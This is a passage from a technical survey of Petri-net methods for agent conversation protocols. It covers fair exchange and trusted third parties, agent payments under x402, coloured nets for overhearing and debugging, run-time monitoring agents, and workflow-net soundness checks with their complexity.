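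Ignoring the conditions on transitions adds runs that cannot really happen. A claim that something bad never occurs still holds, because a step that is unreachable with the extra runs is also unreachable without them. The check can raise false alarms, though, since it can mark an unsafe transition whose condition never holds. A claim that a harmless way out exists can also be wrong. For example, the assistant may rely on t3 to get away from t4 when t3's condition is false.

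De Leoni and colleagues give the example of a bank process that checks a credit request, then opens the loan and informs the customer in parallel. If the bank has refused the request, the condition on opening the loan is false, and the token waiting there can never move. The process therefore gets stuck on every refusal, even though the net looks fine when its conditions are ignored.

They also show that a net can be checked exactly if its conditions compare variables with fixed values and do no arithmetic. The fixed values divide a variable's possible values into intervals, and all the values within one interval behave alike, so testing one representative of each is enough. With k fixed values there are 2k + 1 representatives. The assistant knows its owner's limit, so it could put 110 into the conditions of the bidding net before checking it. It would then have three prices to test, say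 100, 110 and 120. The test at 100 shows that an assistant that must avoid t2 is stuck. The test at 110 would catch the earlier mistake of writing "below 110" and "above 110". De Leoni and colleagues implemented their method as a plug-in for ProM, a tool for analysing business processes, and tried it on models of real processes. An agent that used it would need Pred labels limited to simple comparisons, instead of the open-ended conditions that de Silva and colleagues allow.

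### Asking for a promise

Some preconditions depend on what the other agent does later, so analysing the assistant's own net cannot show whether they will hold. A place labelled to receive tickets only records the auctioneer's statement that tickets will come. De Silva and colleagues therefore have the agent ask its partner for a guarantee at run time, immediately before any action with a future precondition. In their example, a buyer about to send its credit card number asks, "will you promise to send me the Receipt". The buyer pays if the partner gives the guarantee, and otherwise ends the conversation after some negotiation. Past preconditions need no guarantee because they already hold.

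Before answering, the partner compares the request with its own protocol to find out whether it can send the message. This makes the guarantee useful between honest agents whose protocols do not match. For example, if the seller's net has no transition that sends a receipt, the buyer finds out before it pays.

"Can send" is ambiguous in the same way as the template for Pay. When an auctioneer receives a guarantee request along with a bid, its net may have one path that ends with sending tickets and another that ends with a rejection, and an honest auctioneer does not yet know which it will take. If it says yes because one path leads to the tickets, the guarantee means little. If it says yes only when all paths do, it must refuse every bidder that sends payment with its bid.

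A dishonest partner can falsely say yes. The buyer cannot see the seller's net, and even a correct net does not force the seller to follow it. De Silva and colleagues call the guarantee a partial solution. Delivery after payment is a liveness property in Lamport's sense, and Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner (2003), in *Fair Exchange*, cite a theoretical result by Schneider that no mechanism can automatically enforce such a property without assumptions about the misbehaving party. The buyer's software can prevent it from paying too early but cannot make the seller deliver.

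### Why two distrustful agents need a third

Researchers in cryptography and distributed systems call this problem fair exchange. Two parties, A and B, each have an item and a description of what they want in return. Pagnia and colleagues require three things of a protocol. If both parties follow it and the items match the descriptions, both get what they want. A party that follows the protocol always reaches an end. If somebody cheats, no honest party loses anything valuable.

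In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot achieve fair exchange on their own. Pagnia and colleagues retell the proof as follows. Suppose such a protocol exists. It consists of rounds, each with a message from A to B and one back. Let n be the round in which A first has enough information to possess B's item. Because B distrusts A, B takes part in round n only if it already has enough of A's item from an earlier round. But then B could have stopped before round n with A's item, leaving A with nothing, so the protocol is not fair. The argument is about items that are useful only as a whole, like a ticket or a card number. Adding a guarantee does not solve the problem, since a request and a promise only add another round of messages. *On solving fair exchange and related distributed problems in Byzantine environments* has a similar result for networks of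 many processes, some of which may misbehave arbitrarily. No solution exists without an identified process that all the others can trust beforehand.

A trusted third party, or trustee, makes the problem easy. Both parties send it their items, and it checks them and passes them on. In the earlier net, where a buyer and a seller each wait for the other to go first, the trustee in effect fuses the two transitions into a single transition that takes a token from each of c0 and d0 and adds a token to each of c1 and d1. The parties must know what protocol the trustee follows, and the trustee must eventually answer every request.

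The trusted third party does not have to handle every exchange. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging digital signatures, which might represent an electronic cheque or an airline ticket. It needs the third party only if one side cheats or crashes, and either side can always force a timely and fair end without the other's cooperation. Other optimistic protocols rely on items that the third party can revoke. Pagnia and colleagues mention credit card payments and airline tickets, which can be cancelled until the customer has taken the flight. They advise the owner of a revocable item to send it first. A travel assistant could therefore pay by card before receiving the tickets, provided that somebody who can reverse the payment will hear its complaint. A signed guarantee would help as evidence in a dispute.

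Revocation can return the money, but the auctioneer may keep a copy of the card number. De Silva and colleagues use one template, Pay, for both the payment and the disclosure, although the two need different protection. A trustee protects the payment better than a promise does. The card number stays secret only if it is not sent, so the access list and the alternative through t5 are still necessary.

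A trustee also has to know what counts as the right item. Pagnia and colleagues consider letting each party send the trustee a small program that examines the other's item, but this means running code from strangers. A dishonest buyer could write a program that sends the item to the buyer and then reports that it does not match, so that the trustee calls off the exchange and the buyer gets the goods without paying. Pagnia and colleagues discuss three defences. The trustee can offer ready-made checks that the parties only fill in, scan the program for commands that send data, or run it in a sandbox that stops any forbidden command. Scanning resembles the analysis of a received net, and in their view it gives less confidence than a sandbox because a dishonest author can hide a harmful action in innocent-looking code.

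### Paying between agents in 2026

Software agents now make such payments in large numbers, and many of these payments have the weakness that de Silva and colleagues tried to fix with a promise. The x402 standard, which Coinbase released in May 2025, lets an agent pay for a web service with cryptocurrency without opening an account. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 million payments, worth $24 million, in the standard's first seven months. The agent asks for a service, receives a price, signs a payment and repeats its request. The provider does the work but hands over the result only after the payment has gone through on the blockchain. If the provider fails or cheats at this point, the agent has paid and gets nothing. The provider also takes a risk, since it does the work before the payment is final.

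An intermediary called a facilitator checks the payments and submits them, but it is not a trustee because it does not check that the provider has done the work. According to *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), the protocol does not force the facilitator to behave correctly, and the client cannot verify that it does. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two forms of x402 payment. In one, the money goes directly to the provider. In the other, it goes to something closer to a trustee, a shared escrow contract. This is a program on the blockchain that holds the money and later releases it to the provider, minus fees for the platform and an evaluator.

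Li and colleagues propose a technical substitute for the promise. The provider runs the request inside a protected part of its processor, which its own operating system cannot read or alter and which can prove to others what program it is running. This hardware encrypts the result with a secret number t and sends the encrypted result with a pre-signature, an incomplete signature on the payment that only t can complete. A service acting for the client checks the pre-signature and approves the payment. To collect the money, the provider has to reveal t, either directly or by publishing the completed signature on the blockchain, from which the client's service can calculate t. The service then uses t to decrypt the result.

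This does not contradict Even and Yacobi, because the design has trusted third parties. Li and colleagues assume that the hardware works as specified, that the manufacturer's system for proving this can be trusted, and that the blockchain eventually processes every valid transaction. They do not consider attacks that extract secrets through side channels such as timing. The hardware proves only that a particular program produced the result. Validating that the program does what the buyer wanted still requires a description precise enough for the buyer to check.

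## Nets of whole conversations, used to follow and debug them

While de Silva was working out how an agent might check a net before running it, other researchers were using nets to track conversations already under way. The marking shows what stage a conversation has reached, so a program that moves the tokens as messages pass can work out which messages may come next and report any that don't fit. Most of these projects needed tokens that hold more information than the plain marks used so far.

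### Tokens that carry data

In a coloured Petri net, every token has a value, which can be a name, a number or an entire message. The name comes from early attempts to tell tokens apart by colouring them (Nowostawski, Purvis and Cranefield, 2001, *A Layered Approach for Modelling Agent Conversations*). Each place accepts values of one type, called its colour set. Each arrow has an expression, usually with variables, that determines which values a firing takes or adds. A transition can also have a guard, a true-or-false condition on the variables. The transition is enabled if some choice of values makes the guard true and matches tokens in its input places.

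In a coloured version of the request-reply net, b is a buyer, s a seller, q a question and a an answer:

| Transition | Takes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends | (b, s, q) from b0 | (b, s, q) to b1 and to req |
| Seller receives | s from s0, (b, s, q) from req | (s, b, q) to s1 |
| Seller sends | (s, b, q) from s1 | s to s2, (s, b, a) to rep |
| Buyer receives, if a is the kind of answer q asks for | (b, s, q) from b1, (s, b, a) from rep | (b, s, a) to b2 |

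Suppose the buyer asks two sellers, X and Y, for a price, and X replies with 90. Now b1 holds (buyer, X, price) and (buyer, Y, price), and rep holds (X, buyer, 90). "Buyer receives" can fire only with s = X, which leaves (buyer, Y, price) in b1 and shows that Y has yet to answer. If the tokens were plain marks, b1 would hold two identical ones, and the net would accept a second reply from X as the missing reply from Y.

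The guard on the last transition follows FIPA's Query protocol, in which a question is either a query-if, asking whether something is true, or a query-ref, asking for a particular thing. Gutnik and Kaminka store the original question's type in an extra place so their net can reject a yes-or-no answer to a question about a price.

Coloured tokens can carry the prices and results that de Silva's labelled nets keep in a memory outside the net. With coloured tokens, the marking is again the whole state, and a card number in a request is visible as part of a token in req.

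The drawing also stays small, with eight places whether the buyer asks one seller or ten. *A Scalable Petri Net Representation of Interaction Protocols for Overhearing*, an earlier and shorter paper by Gutnik and Kaminka, compares the difference between coloured and plain nets to that between a high-level programming language and assembly code. But colouring the net does not reduce the number of reachable markings. Each of k conversations goes through its five markings independently, so the net has 5^k reachable markings, or 9,765,625 for ten sellers, even if each seller has only one possible answer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check the net in advance, but not for a program that follows the conversations, because it only needs the current marking.

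### The Otago nets

Nowostawski, Purvis and Cranefield distinguish a protocol (a pattern of messages) from a conversation (one run of the protocol) and a policy (a participant's strategy within the rules). In their version of the contract net, a manager calls for proposals from contractors. One policy is to wait for two proposals, accept the better one, reject the other, and issue a new call if the chosen contractor fails. Another is to keep the second proposal in reserve. Both policies follow the same protocol, and the guards and arrow expressions encode the difference between them.

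Some events can interrupt a conversation at almost any point, as when a chess player stops a tournament game to ask for a ruling. Nowostawski and colleagues put these events in a second net above the first, because adding them to every stage would make the protocol unreadable. Their prototype could run such nets and add participants during a conversation. It had no display, so a developer had to debug by reading printouts of the marking.

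The group then gave each role its own net, with an In place for arriving messages and an Out place for departing ones (Purvis, Cranefield and colleagues, 2002, *Multi-Agent System Interaction Protocols in a Dynamically Changing Environment*). No arrow connects one agent's Out to another's In. The message system carries tokens between them and may lose some. An agent that makes several requests keeps a token for each one the other side has agreed to, and accepts a result only if it matches one of these tokens.

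Their example is a national park whose rangers call in medics, climbers and pilots during an emergency. A specialist's agent may not know the protocol the others use, so the group's manager sends it the net, written in XML, inside a FIPA "propose" message. The newcomer reads the net, sends back an acceptance if it agrees, and can then take part. This is much the same exchange that de Silva had in mind, but adds a working implementation and the machine-readable format that de Silva's scheme lacked.

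Purvis and colleagues describe no safety check between reading the net and accepting it. They mention that analysis tools can find unwanted loops and deadlocks, but only as a help to designers. The omission seems serious, because transitions in these nets can have action code, which runs when the transition fires. The transition "Fulfill request", for example, carries out the request itself. Purvis and colleagues do not specify whether this code is sent with the net. If it is, the newcomer runs a program written by somebody it has just met. If it isn't, the newcomer must supply its own code, and the agents need a shared vocabulary of functions, as in de Silva's scheme. A medic's agent may have good reason to trust the park's manager. But Purvis and colleagues also propose using the nets in electronic markets, where an agent would have less reason to trust the organiser.

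Their market example is the card game Pit, in which players swap commodity cards until somebody has all nine of one kind. Two players who have accepted each other's bids send their cards and keep a copy of what they sent. If the other player's cards do not arrive in time, a player returns the copy to its hand. If A's cards reach B but B's cards go missing, A takes back its copy while B keeps the cards it received. Both players then hold the cards A sent, and nobody holds the ones B sent. Both have followed their own nets exactly, and neither can see the problem in its own marking, though somebody watching both sides could.

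### Following conversations from outside

Gutnik and Kaminka study this outside view, which they call overhearing. An overhearing agent takes no part in the conversations and sees only the participants' messages, not what they do internally. A typical task would be to follow a contractor negotiating with many partners at once and notice when one negotiation fails. Gutnik and Kaminka compared the nets that earlier projects had used and asked how well each would suit this task.

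Some of those nets have places only for the participants' stages, and a token's movement implies that a message has passed. This works if the observer can read the participants' internal state. An overhearer can't, so its net also needs a place, like m1 in the bidding net, for every message it may hear.

A net can represent the stages of a conversation with individual or joint places. The request-reply net has individual places, b0 to b2 for the buyer and s0 to s2 for the seller. In principle, each role needs two places for every message, one for before and one for after, so the net's size grows with M × R for M messages and R roles. A joint place represents the stage of the whole conversation, and if messages always arrive, the size grows only with M.

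A joint version of the request-reply net would have three stages: nobody has asked yet, the seller has the question, and the buyer has the answer. None of these corresponds to the markings M1 and M3, where a message is in transit. If the request gets lost, the overhearer's token moves to "the seller has the question" and stays there, although the seller is still listening. With joint places for every combination of stages, including the faulty ones, the net's size would be on the order of M^R, and a net with individual places would then be smaller.

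The remaining choice is how to follow C conversations at once. One can copy the net for each, or use a single coloured net in which the tokens identify the conversation, at a cost of about log C bits per token. Gutnik and Kaminka give these sizes:

| | A copy of the net per conversation | One coloured net |
|---|---|---|
| Individual places | M × R × C | M × R + C log C |
| Joint places | M × C | M + C log C |

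Gutnik and Kaminka put the Otago role nets in the top right cell. The bottom left has the nets of Poutakidis and colleagues and the layered nets of Nowostawski and colleagues, who drew a contract net with three contractors as three copies of the same part. The bottom right was empty, and Gutnik and Kaminka designed their own coloured net to fill it. For the FIPA contract net, it has eight joint places and seven message places. Following 100 negotiations would take 1,500 places with a separate copy of the net for each, or 15 places and 100 tokens with the coloured net. These are counts, not measurements. The running time should be about the same for all four designs, since an overhearer has to process every message in each of them.

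Gutnik and Kaminka also give a procedure for turning an Agent UML diagram into a coloured net:

1. Create the joint place for the start of the conversation and put it in a queue.
2. Take a place from the queue. Add a message place for each message that can come next, and a joint place for each resulting stage.
3. Connect these with transitions, and add the colours, guards and deadlines.
4. Put each new joint place in the queue, unless the conversation ends there.
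5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The contract net takes four rounds, which add the call for proposals, the replies, the manager's decision, and the report on the finished work. In the second round, the guards let a proposal through only if its time stamp is before the deadline. In the third, they let the manager accept or reject only after the deadline.

A person still has to fill in some details, and the procedure handles only two roles. Gutnik and Kaminka converted a three-role FIPA brokering protocol by hand. Deadlines are also inexact because the time stamps can come from the overhearer's clock when it hears the message, so a proposal that reaches the manager just in time may seem late to the overhearer.

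### A debugger that compares messages with nets

The debugger by Poutakidis, Padgham and Winikoff of RMIT University in Melbourne uses plain Petri nets. It is an agent that receives a copy of every message in the system. Each copy must include the sender, the receiver, the message type and an identifier for the conversation.

The debugger has a library of protocols, which its developers have translated from Agent UML into nets, but it isn't told which protocol a given pair of agents is using. When a conversation starts, it sets up every net that could begin with the first message, then drops any net that a later message contradicts. After each message, it fires all the transitions it can and checks for errors. A token left in a message place means that the message was unexpected. It is also an error if tokens remain outside the final places when a protocol should be complete, or if the conversation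 no longer fits any net in the library.

In the main example, a merchant asks a bank to authorise a card payment, the bank asks for the card details, and the merchant sends them. The bank may then approve the payment, reject it, or send both a rejection and a fraud warning in either order, for instance if the card is stolen. In the test conversation, the bank approves the payment and then sends a fraud warning. After the approval, the only token is in a final place, so no transition can use the warning. The debugger reports that the merchant was not expecting any more messages.

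The "either order" part is easy to translate wrongly. Poutakidis and colleagues let the first of the two messages trigger a transition that splits the token in two, so that one half waits for the rejection and the other for the warning. The transition also puts that message's token back, because the half that is waiting for it still needs it. If the transition did not require a message, it could fire before the bank had sent anything, and the net would then be unable to handle an approval.

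Poutakidis and colleagues also tried the debugger on FIPA's request, query and call-for-proposals protocols. They report that it found every incorrect exchange and raised no false alarms, but they don't say how many conversations they tested. Its method has some weaknesses that such tests would probably not reveal:

- Dropping nets one by one can hide an error. If the library had a second protocol with the same opening that allowed a fraud warning after an approval, the debugger would switch to it and report nothing, whichever protocol the bank was supposed to follow.
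- The debugger has no clock. If the bank never answers, the net simply stays where it is, and nothing shows that the conversation is over.
- Plain tokens cannot show which of several bidders sent a message. Poutakidis and colleagues suggest coloured tokens for auctions, one colour for each pair of agents.

Some Agent UML diagrams are also ambiguous. The same drawing can mean that one message must come before another, or that the order doesn't matter. A debugger built on the wrong reading would report errors in agents that do what their designers intended. Poutakidis and colleagues therefore translate only the constructs they consider unambiguous.

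### An agent that follows conversations and intervenes

*Assuring Agent Interaction through Run-time Monitoring and Control* (Aldahash, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, describes an Interaction Petri net in which each place stands for an agent and each token for a message. When agent A sends agent B a message, a token appears in A's place, and when B receives it, a transition moves the token to B's place. The token records the sender, receiver, protocol, text, and times of sending and receipt. Since the net contains no protocol, it can follow conversations in any number of protocols at once. Every pair of agents needs a transition in each direction, so n agents need n(n − 1) transitions, which is 72 for nine agents.

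A "governing agent" reads the marking at regular intervals and looks for five faults.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Lost message | A token is still in its sender's place. |
| Transmission delay | A message took longer to arrive than a set limit. |
| Protocol delay | The last message of a conversation has not arrived within a set time. |
| Busy-wait | An agent receives a new request while it is handling another. |
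| Termination | The label on an agent's place shows that the agent has stopped running. |

The first sign also covers messages still in transit, so the number of messages counted as lost depends partly on when the governing agent checks.

Unlike the RMIT debugger, the governing agent acts on what it finds. Aldahash tested this in a simulation where nine agents explore a grid and cooperate to collect treasure. Messages reach only agents within three steps of the sender, and wells destroy agents that step into them. The governing agent forwards lost messages, replaces destroyed agents, and tells the others about delays. The averages over 100 runs are as follows.

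| | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations completed | 13% | 52% |
| Treasure collected | 53% | 87% |
| Messages lost | 89% | 77% |
| Agents destroyed | 70% | 55% |

The improvement is large, but it isn't clear how much comes from detecting faults. Replacements raised the number of agents to as many as 12, and the thesis assumes that the governing agent's own messages always arrive. Extra agents and a more reliable channel would probably have helped even without a net. When Aldahash split the grid between two machines, each with its own governing agent, intervention raised the share of completed conversations only from 24% to 32%, and the share of treasure from 53% to 78%.

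The second test was an auction in which six bidders had the same budget and the same bidding rule, so the fastest bid won each round. In the ten auctions that the thesis shows in detail, two bidders had at least 90% of their bids accepted and the others had none. When the governing agent detects a late call for bids, it has the auctioneer go back to an earlier price and wait for everybody. With this rule, all the bidders had some bids accepted, though two still did far better than the rest. The auctions also became much longer, with each bidder receiving between 145 and 258 calls, compared with at most 42 before. Aldahash had set the limit for a "late" message to catch the slowest 20%, but in the longer auctions as many as two thirds of some bidders' calls counted as late, perhaps because the extra rounds slowed the traffic.

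Aldahash also compared the Interaction Petri net with Gutnik and Kaminka's design. The two took about the same time to look for faults, averaging 12.8 and 14.7 milliseconds in the treasure hunt and 1.4 and 1.9 in the auction. They differ more when messages arrive out of order. If the message that a job is done arrives before the message agreeing to do it, Gutnik and Kaminka's net cannot process it, which Aldahash counts as a limitation. But a net can only detect a message that comes at the wrong time if it contains the right order. The Interaction Petri net doesn't, and the thesis lists unexpected and badly formed messages among the things it does not detect. For example, it would not detect the bank's fraud warning after an approval.

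### Before the run and during it

A check before the run has to allow for every price and every reply. Monitoring is easier because a monitor handles one run at a time, with known values. When the auctioneer's call at 100 arrives, for example, checking "price within limit" only requires comparing two numbers. A monitor can also detect problems that analysing the protocol cannot reveal, such as a lost message, a crashed agent, or a bank that breaks its own rules. De Silva's run-time guarantee obtains a promise from the partner, and a monitor can check whether the partner has kept it by an agreed date.

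The monitors in this section are built on the assumption that the protocol is correct, however. If an auctioneer's net requires a bidder's card number and the bidder sends it, every message fits the protocol. The RMIT debugger would report no error, and the governing agent would register only a message that arrived on time. Adding a rule against sending card numbers would not prevent the disclosure in either system, because the auctioneer would already have the number when the monitor reported it. The message has to be stopped before it is sent, as the assistant does when it refuses to fire a transition it has marked unsafe.

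A central monitor is also one more party that receives the agents' messages. The RMIT debugger can work without the messages' contents, but the tokens in the Interaction Petri net include the text, so the governing agent would have the card number. Aldahash assumes that agents are willing to share this information, and notes that adversarial agents might not be.

Monitors also have trouble with liveness properties in Lamport's sense. If the tickets have not arrived, no finite record of messages can prove that they never will. A time limit avoids this problem by replacing "eventually" with "by Friday", but the monitor then treats a slow seller and a dishonest one alike.

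The main limitation of a monitor is that it covers only the runs that take place. In the first of the crosstalk designs that Esparza describes, two agents get stuck only if both ask a question at the same time. A debugger could follow thousands of their conversations without seeing this, and would detect it only once the agents were stuck. The reachability graph can be built before either agent sends anything, and it includes the marking in which they are stuck.

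## Checking that a conversation can always finish

Building a reachability graph for a FIPA protocol requires first turning its Agent UML diagram into a net. Gutnik and Kaminka's procedure does this for an overhearer. *Open Protocol Design for Complex Interactions in Multi-agent Systems* (Mazouzi, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Haddad, 2002) does it for a designer who wants to check a protocol before any agent uses it. Its nets are coloured, so the tokens carry data, and global, so one net includes all the roles.

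### From diagram to net

The translation has six steps:

1. Turn each role's column into a chain of places and transitions. The tokens that move along it are the names of the agents in that role.
2. For each message, add a place between two chains, with an arrow from the sender's transition and an arrow to the receiver's.
3. Label the sending and receiving transitions with their messages.
4. Add transitions for what an agent does with a message after receiving it, including any decision, and put them between receiving and sending.
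5. Give each chain a start place that holds a token at the beginning, and one or more final transitions.
6. Choose the data that the tokens carry, and write the guards. A message token has a source, a destination and a content.

Some symbols in the diagrams need rules of their own.

| In the diagram | In the net |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several messages | One transition per message type, with a filter on its input arrow that admits only that type |
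| Any number of several messages, or none | A decision that makes each message true or false, one transition for each message, and one for the case where all are false |
| Parallel messages | One transition that starts all the branches |
| A message whose sender waits for receipt | An extra place for the acknowledgement |
| Several senders or recipients | Places that accept the names of all the agents concerned |
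| A loop | A place that leads from the loop's last transition back to its first, which has a guard |

Mazouzi and colleagues offer these as guidelines. They think nobody can automate the translation, because Agent UML is informal and nets are formal. Cabac and Moldt (2004), in *Formal semantics for AUML agent interaction protocol diagrams*, avoid this difficulty by deciding what each element of a diagram means and mapping it to a ready-made piece of Petri net code, so a diagram determines a net. A designer who meant something else by the same diagram will get a net for a protocol different from the one they intended.

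Translating a protocol diagram into a net by hand can reveal faults before any analysis. In FIPA's request-when protocol, one agent asks another to do something once a condition holds, and the other may refuse, agree, or report a failure or a result. Mazouzi and colleagues found that the participant's half of the net was correct but that the initiator's half did not distinguish success from failure. The diagram joins the initiator's activities in one continuous line whichever answer arrives, so an initiator that follows it literally carries on with the protocol after a refusal, when it should stop.

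One example is a vote on whether to admit a newcomer to a group of N agents in an electronic market. The group's representative sends its successor a request that contains the proposal P and a list R of the votes so far. Each agent adds its vote, and a guard checks whether it is the last one. If it is not, it passes the request on. If it is, it sends the list back to the representative, who announces the result. The circular vote takes N messages, against 2(N − 1) if the representative asks every member separately, so ten agents need 10 messages instead of 18. However, every voter can read the earlier votes and could change them, or could stop the vote by keeping the request. The net does not show these problems because it describes only agents that follow the protocol.

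### Properties of a correct protocol

Mazouzi and colleagues list seven properties to check. Some depend only on the shape of a net, so a designer can test them before fixing the number of agents. Others depend on the starting marking.

| Property | Meaning for a protocol |
|---|---|
| Structural liveness | There is a starting state from which the conversation never gets stuck. |
| Cyclic occurrences | There is a way to run the protocol that repeats every step forever. |
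| Consistency | There is a way to run it that uses every step and lets an agent return to its initial state. |
| Boundedness | Messages do not pile up unprocessed. |
| Accessibility | The conversation can get from its start to a desired state. |
| Absence of deadlock | In every state that the conversation can reach, some step is possible. |
| Liveness | Every step always remains possible later, whatever the agents decide. |

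Most of these properties suit a service that runs forever better than they suit a conversation. The request-reply net fails the last two only because it ends. Mazouzi and colleagues say that repeating every step forever is often undesirable in a protocol, and they mark the possible results of a conversation with final transitions. But none of the listed properties requires that the agents can always reach one of these results with no message left over.

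*Formalization and Pre-Validation for Interaction Protocols in Multiagent Systems*, which also checks agent protocols with Petri nets, calls passing such elementary tests "pre-validity" because these tests do not prove that a negotiation protocol is completely valid.

### Workflow nets and soundness

Researchers on business processes already had a property requiring that a process can always finish. In *Modelling and Analysis of Agent Protocols with Petri Nets*, Lehmann and Moldt (2004) connected that research to agent protocols by treating several interacting agents as a distributed workflow, a business process whose steps happen in different places. They could then apply known Petri net methods to it.

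*The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) defines a workflow net as a Petri net with a start place i that no transition adds tokens to and an end place f that no transition takes tokens from, where every other node lies on some path from i to f. Putting one token in i starts a case, which here is a conversation.

A workflow net is sound if it meets three requirements:

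- It can always finish. From every reachable marking, the net can reach one with a token in f.
- It finishes cleanly. When f has a token, it has exactly one, and all the other places are empty.
- It has no dead steps. Every transition can fire in at least one run.

Blondin and colleagues put the first two into one condition, called 1-soundness. With {i} and {f} for the markings that have a single token in i or f, and →* for "can reach in some number of firings", it reads:

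if {i} →* M, then M →* {f}.

This check also ensures that no tokens are left over when the conversation finishes. Each transition lies on a path to f, so it adds a token to at least one place when it fires. If other tokens remain when f gets its token, later firings can move them but can never remove them all, so {f} can no longer be reached.

Adding two transitions turns the request-reply net into a workflow net. "Open" removes the token from i and adds one each to b0 and s0, and "Close" removes one each from b2 and s2 and adds one to f. The resulting net is sound because its seven reachable markings form a single sequence from {i}, through the original five, to {f}.

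Such faults are common in practice. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which more than 20% of the process models in a collection from the software company SAP had flaws such as deadlocks.

### Connecting the end to the start

A tool that can test for liveness and boundedness can also test for soundness. It adds one transition, here called "Restart", that takes a token from f and adds one to i. The original net is sound exactly when the extended net is live and bounded.

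Suppose first that the original net is sound. From any reachable marking, the extended net can finish, restart and then fire any transition, so it is live. If it were unbounded, some run would lead from a marking M to a marking M′ with all the tokens of M and at least one more. The firings that let the net finish cleanly from M are also possible from M′, but there they leave the extra tokens behind, which contradicts soundness.

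Now suppose that the extended net is live and bounded. Because it is live, no transition is dead and Restart can always fire again, so the conversation can always finish. If it could finish with a token left over, Restart would begin the next round with that token still there. Each round could then add another token, so the net would be unbounded.

The test also shows what is wrong. Leftover tokens make the extended net unbounded, while a conversation that gets stuck makes it fail liveness.

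### A contract net with a late bid

*Protocol Engineering for Multi-Agent Interaction*, by El Fallah-Seghrouchni, Haddad and Mazouzi, mentions a formal study that found possible deadlocks in some FIPA protocols. It also extends FIPA's Query protocol so that an agent can put a question to a whole group. The sender accepts the first positive answer, rejects the others, and leaves the protocol once everyone has responded, so one silent agent keeps it waiting. The usual solution is a deadline, as in the contract net, where a manager calls for bids and awards the work, but a deadline can introduce a fault of its own.

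The small example net below has a manager and two bidders, A and B. The manager waits for bids in place w, and the bidders prepare them in places a and b. Places pa and pb hold bids that have arrived. When the deadline passes, the manager can close with a single bid. If it has none, it extends the deadline.

| Transition | Takes a token from | Adds a token to |
|---|---|---|
| Call | i | w, a, b |
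| A bids | a | pa |
| B bids | b | pb |
| Compare bids | w, pa, pb | f |
| Close with A | w, pa | f |
| Close with B | w, pb | f |

It has ten reachable markings:

| Marking | Places with one token | Enabled transitions |
|---|---|---|
| K0 | i | Call |
| K1 | w, a, b | A bids, B bids |
| K2 | w, pa, b | B bids, Close with A |
| K3 | w, a, pb | A bids, Close with B |
| K4 | w, pa, pb | Compare bids, Close with A, Close with B |
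| K5 | f | none |
| K6 | f, b | B bids |
| K7 | f, a | A bids |
| K8 | f, pb | none |
| K9 | f, pa | none |

Only K5 is a clean finish. Suppose A bids, the deadline passes, the manager closes with A, and B's bid arrives afterwards. The net goes through K0, K1, K2 and K6 to K8, where the conversation is over but B's bid is still in pb, and no transition can remove it. The net always gets a token to f and every transition can fire, so it fails only the clean-finish requirement.

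If the manager reuses the net, the leftover bid can lead to a wrong award. After Restart and a new call, the marking has tokens in w, a, b and pb, so "Close with B" can fire immediately. The manager would then award the new job to B based on its bid for the old one. Late bids from B can also accumulate in pb without limit, so the extended net is unbounded.

The net can also get from K4 to K8 by closing with A even though both bids have arrived. A sensible manager would not do this, but an ordinary Petri net cannot require a place to be empty, so it cannot restrict "Close with A" to the case where B's bid is missing. If the manager's program always compares the bids it has, this path is a false alarm, but the path through K6 is still a real error.

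### Three repairs

One repair keeps the conversation open until the other bid has come in. A new place rb stands for "A has won, B's bid is outstanding", and "Close with A" puts its token there instead of in f. A new transition, "Refuse B", takes one token each from rb and pb and adds one to f. A place ra and a transition "Refuse A" do the same when B wins.

The markings K0 to K5 are unchanged. The other four become {rb, b}, {rb, pb}, {ra, a} and {ra, pa}, and each can reach {f}. The net is now sound. The manager can give A the work as soon as it closes, so only the bookkeeping has to wait for B.

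If B has crashed, however, this wait never ends. Soundness does not rule this out, because it means only that the conversation can always finish. The analysis treats "B bids" as available for as long as b has a token, whether or not B is still running.

Another repair gives B a deadline as well. B then either bids or reports that it won't, and the manager ends the conversation when it receives either message. This works only if B's report arrives, so the original problem now applies to that report.

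The third repair is to let "Close with A" empty b and pb, however many tokens they hold, through a reset arc to each place. The net would then have only six reachable markings and would be sound. Blondin, Finkel and colleagues quote a list of business process languages with such a feature, such as the cancellation regions of YAWL and the cancel events of BPMN. Reset arcs suit a single program that runs the whole process. They are harder to justify between separately built agents, because a token in b represents what B is doing, and the manager cannot stop B from sending a bid by deciding that the auction is over.

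A reset in one case can also remove tokens that belong to another. Blondin, Finkel and colleagues give an example of a net that is sound for one token in i but not for two, because a single cancellation can clear the tokens of both cases, and then only one token arrives in f. A net is k-sound if k tokens in i can always become k tokens in f with nothing left over. Generalised soundness requires this for every k.

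Even ordinary nets can behave differently depending on the number of tokens, k. In one of Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt's examples, a single token gets stuck, but two can reach the end together. In another, a single token always reaches the end, but two may get stuck.

The contract net with "Refuse A" and "Refuse B" is sound for every k, because it always has one bid, received or still to come, from each bidder for every open call. It can still be incorrect when several calls are open at once. Without coloured tokens to identify the job, the manager could compare A's bid for one job with B's bid for another, and the net would still end with the right number of tokens.

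### How hard the check is

Ten markings are easy to list, but the number of markings grows exponentially with the number of bidders, as it did for the buyer who asks k sellers at once. A net drawn the same way would also need a separate closing transition for every possible set of bids, or 1,023 transitions for ten bidders.

Mazouzi and colleagues propose checking a coloured net by converting it into a plain one, with a place for each possible token, and then using standard tools. This works if the tokens have finitely many possible values, but the plain net can be very large. In their circular vote among ten agents, the list of yes-or-no votes alone has 1,024 possible values. A place whose tokens each combine an agent, a proposal and such a list would become 10,240 plain places for a single proposal.

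Complexity theory describes how the time or memory needed to check a net in the worst case grows with the size of the net. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially, and EXPSPACE those for which the memory may grow exponentially. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

| Question | Worst case |
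|---|---|
| Is a marking reachable, in any net? | Ackermann-complete |
| Is a marking reachable, in a 1-safe net? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is a workflow net sound for one case? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is a workflow net sound for every number of cases? | PSPACE-complete |
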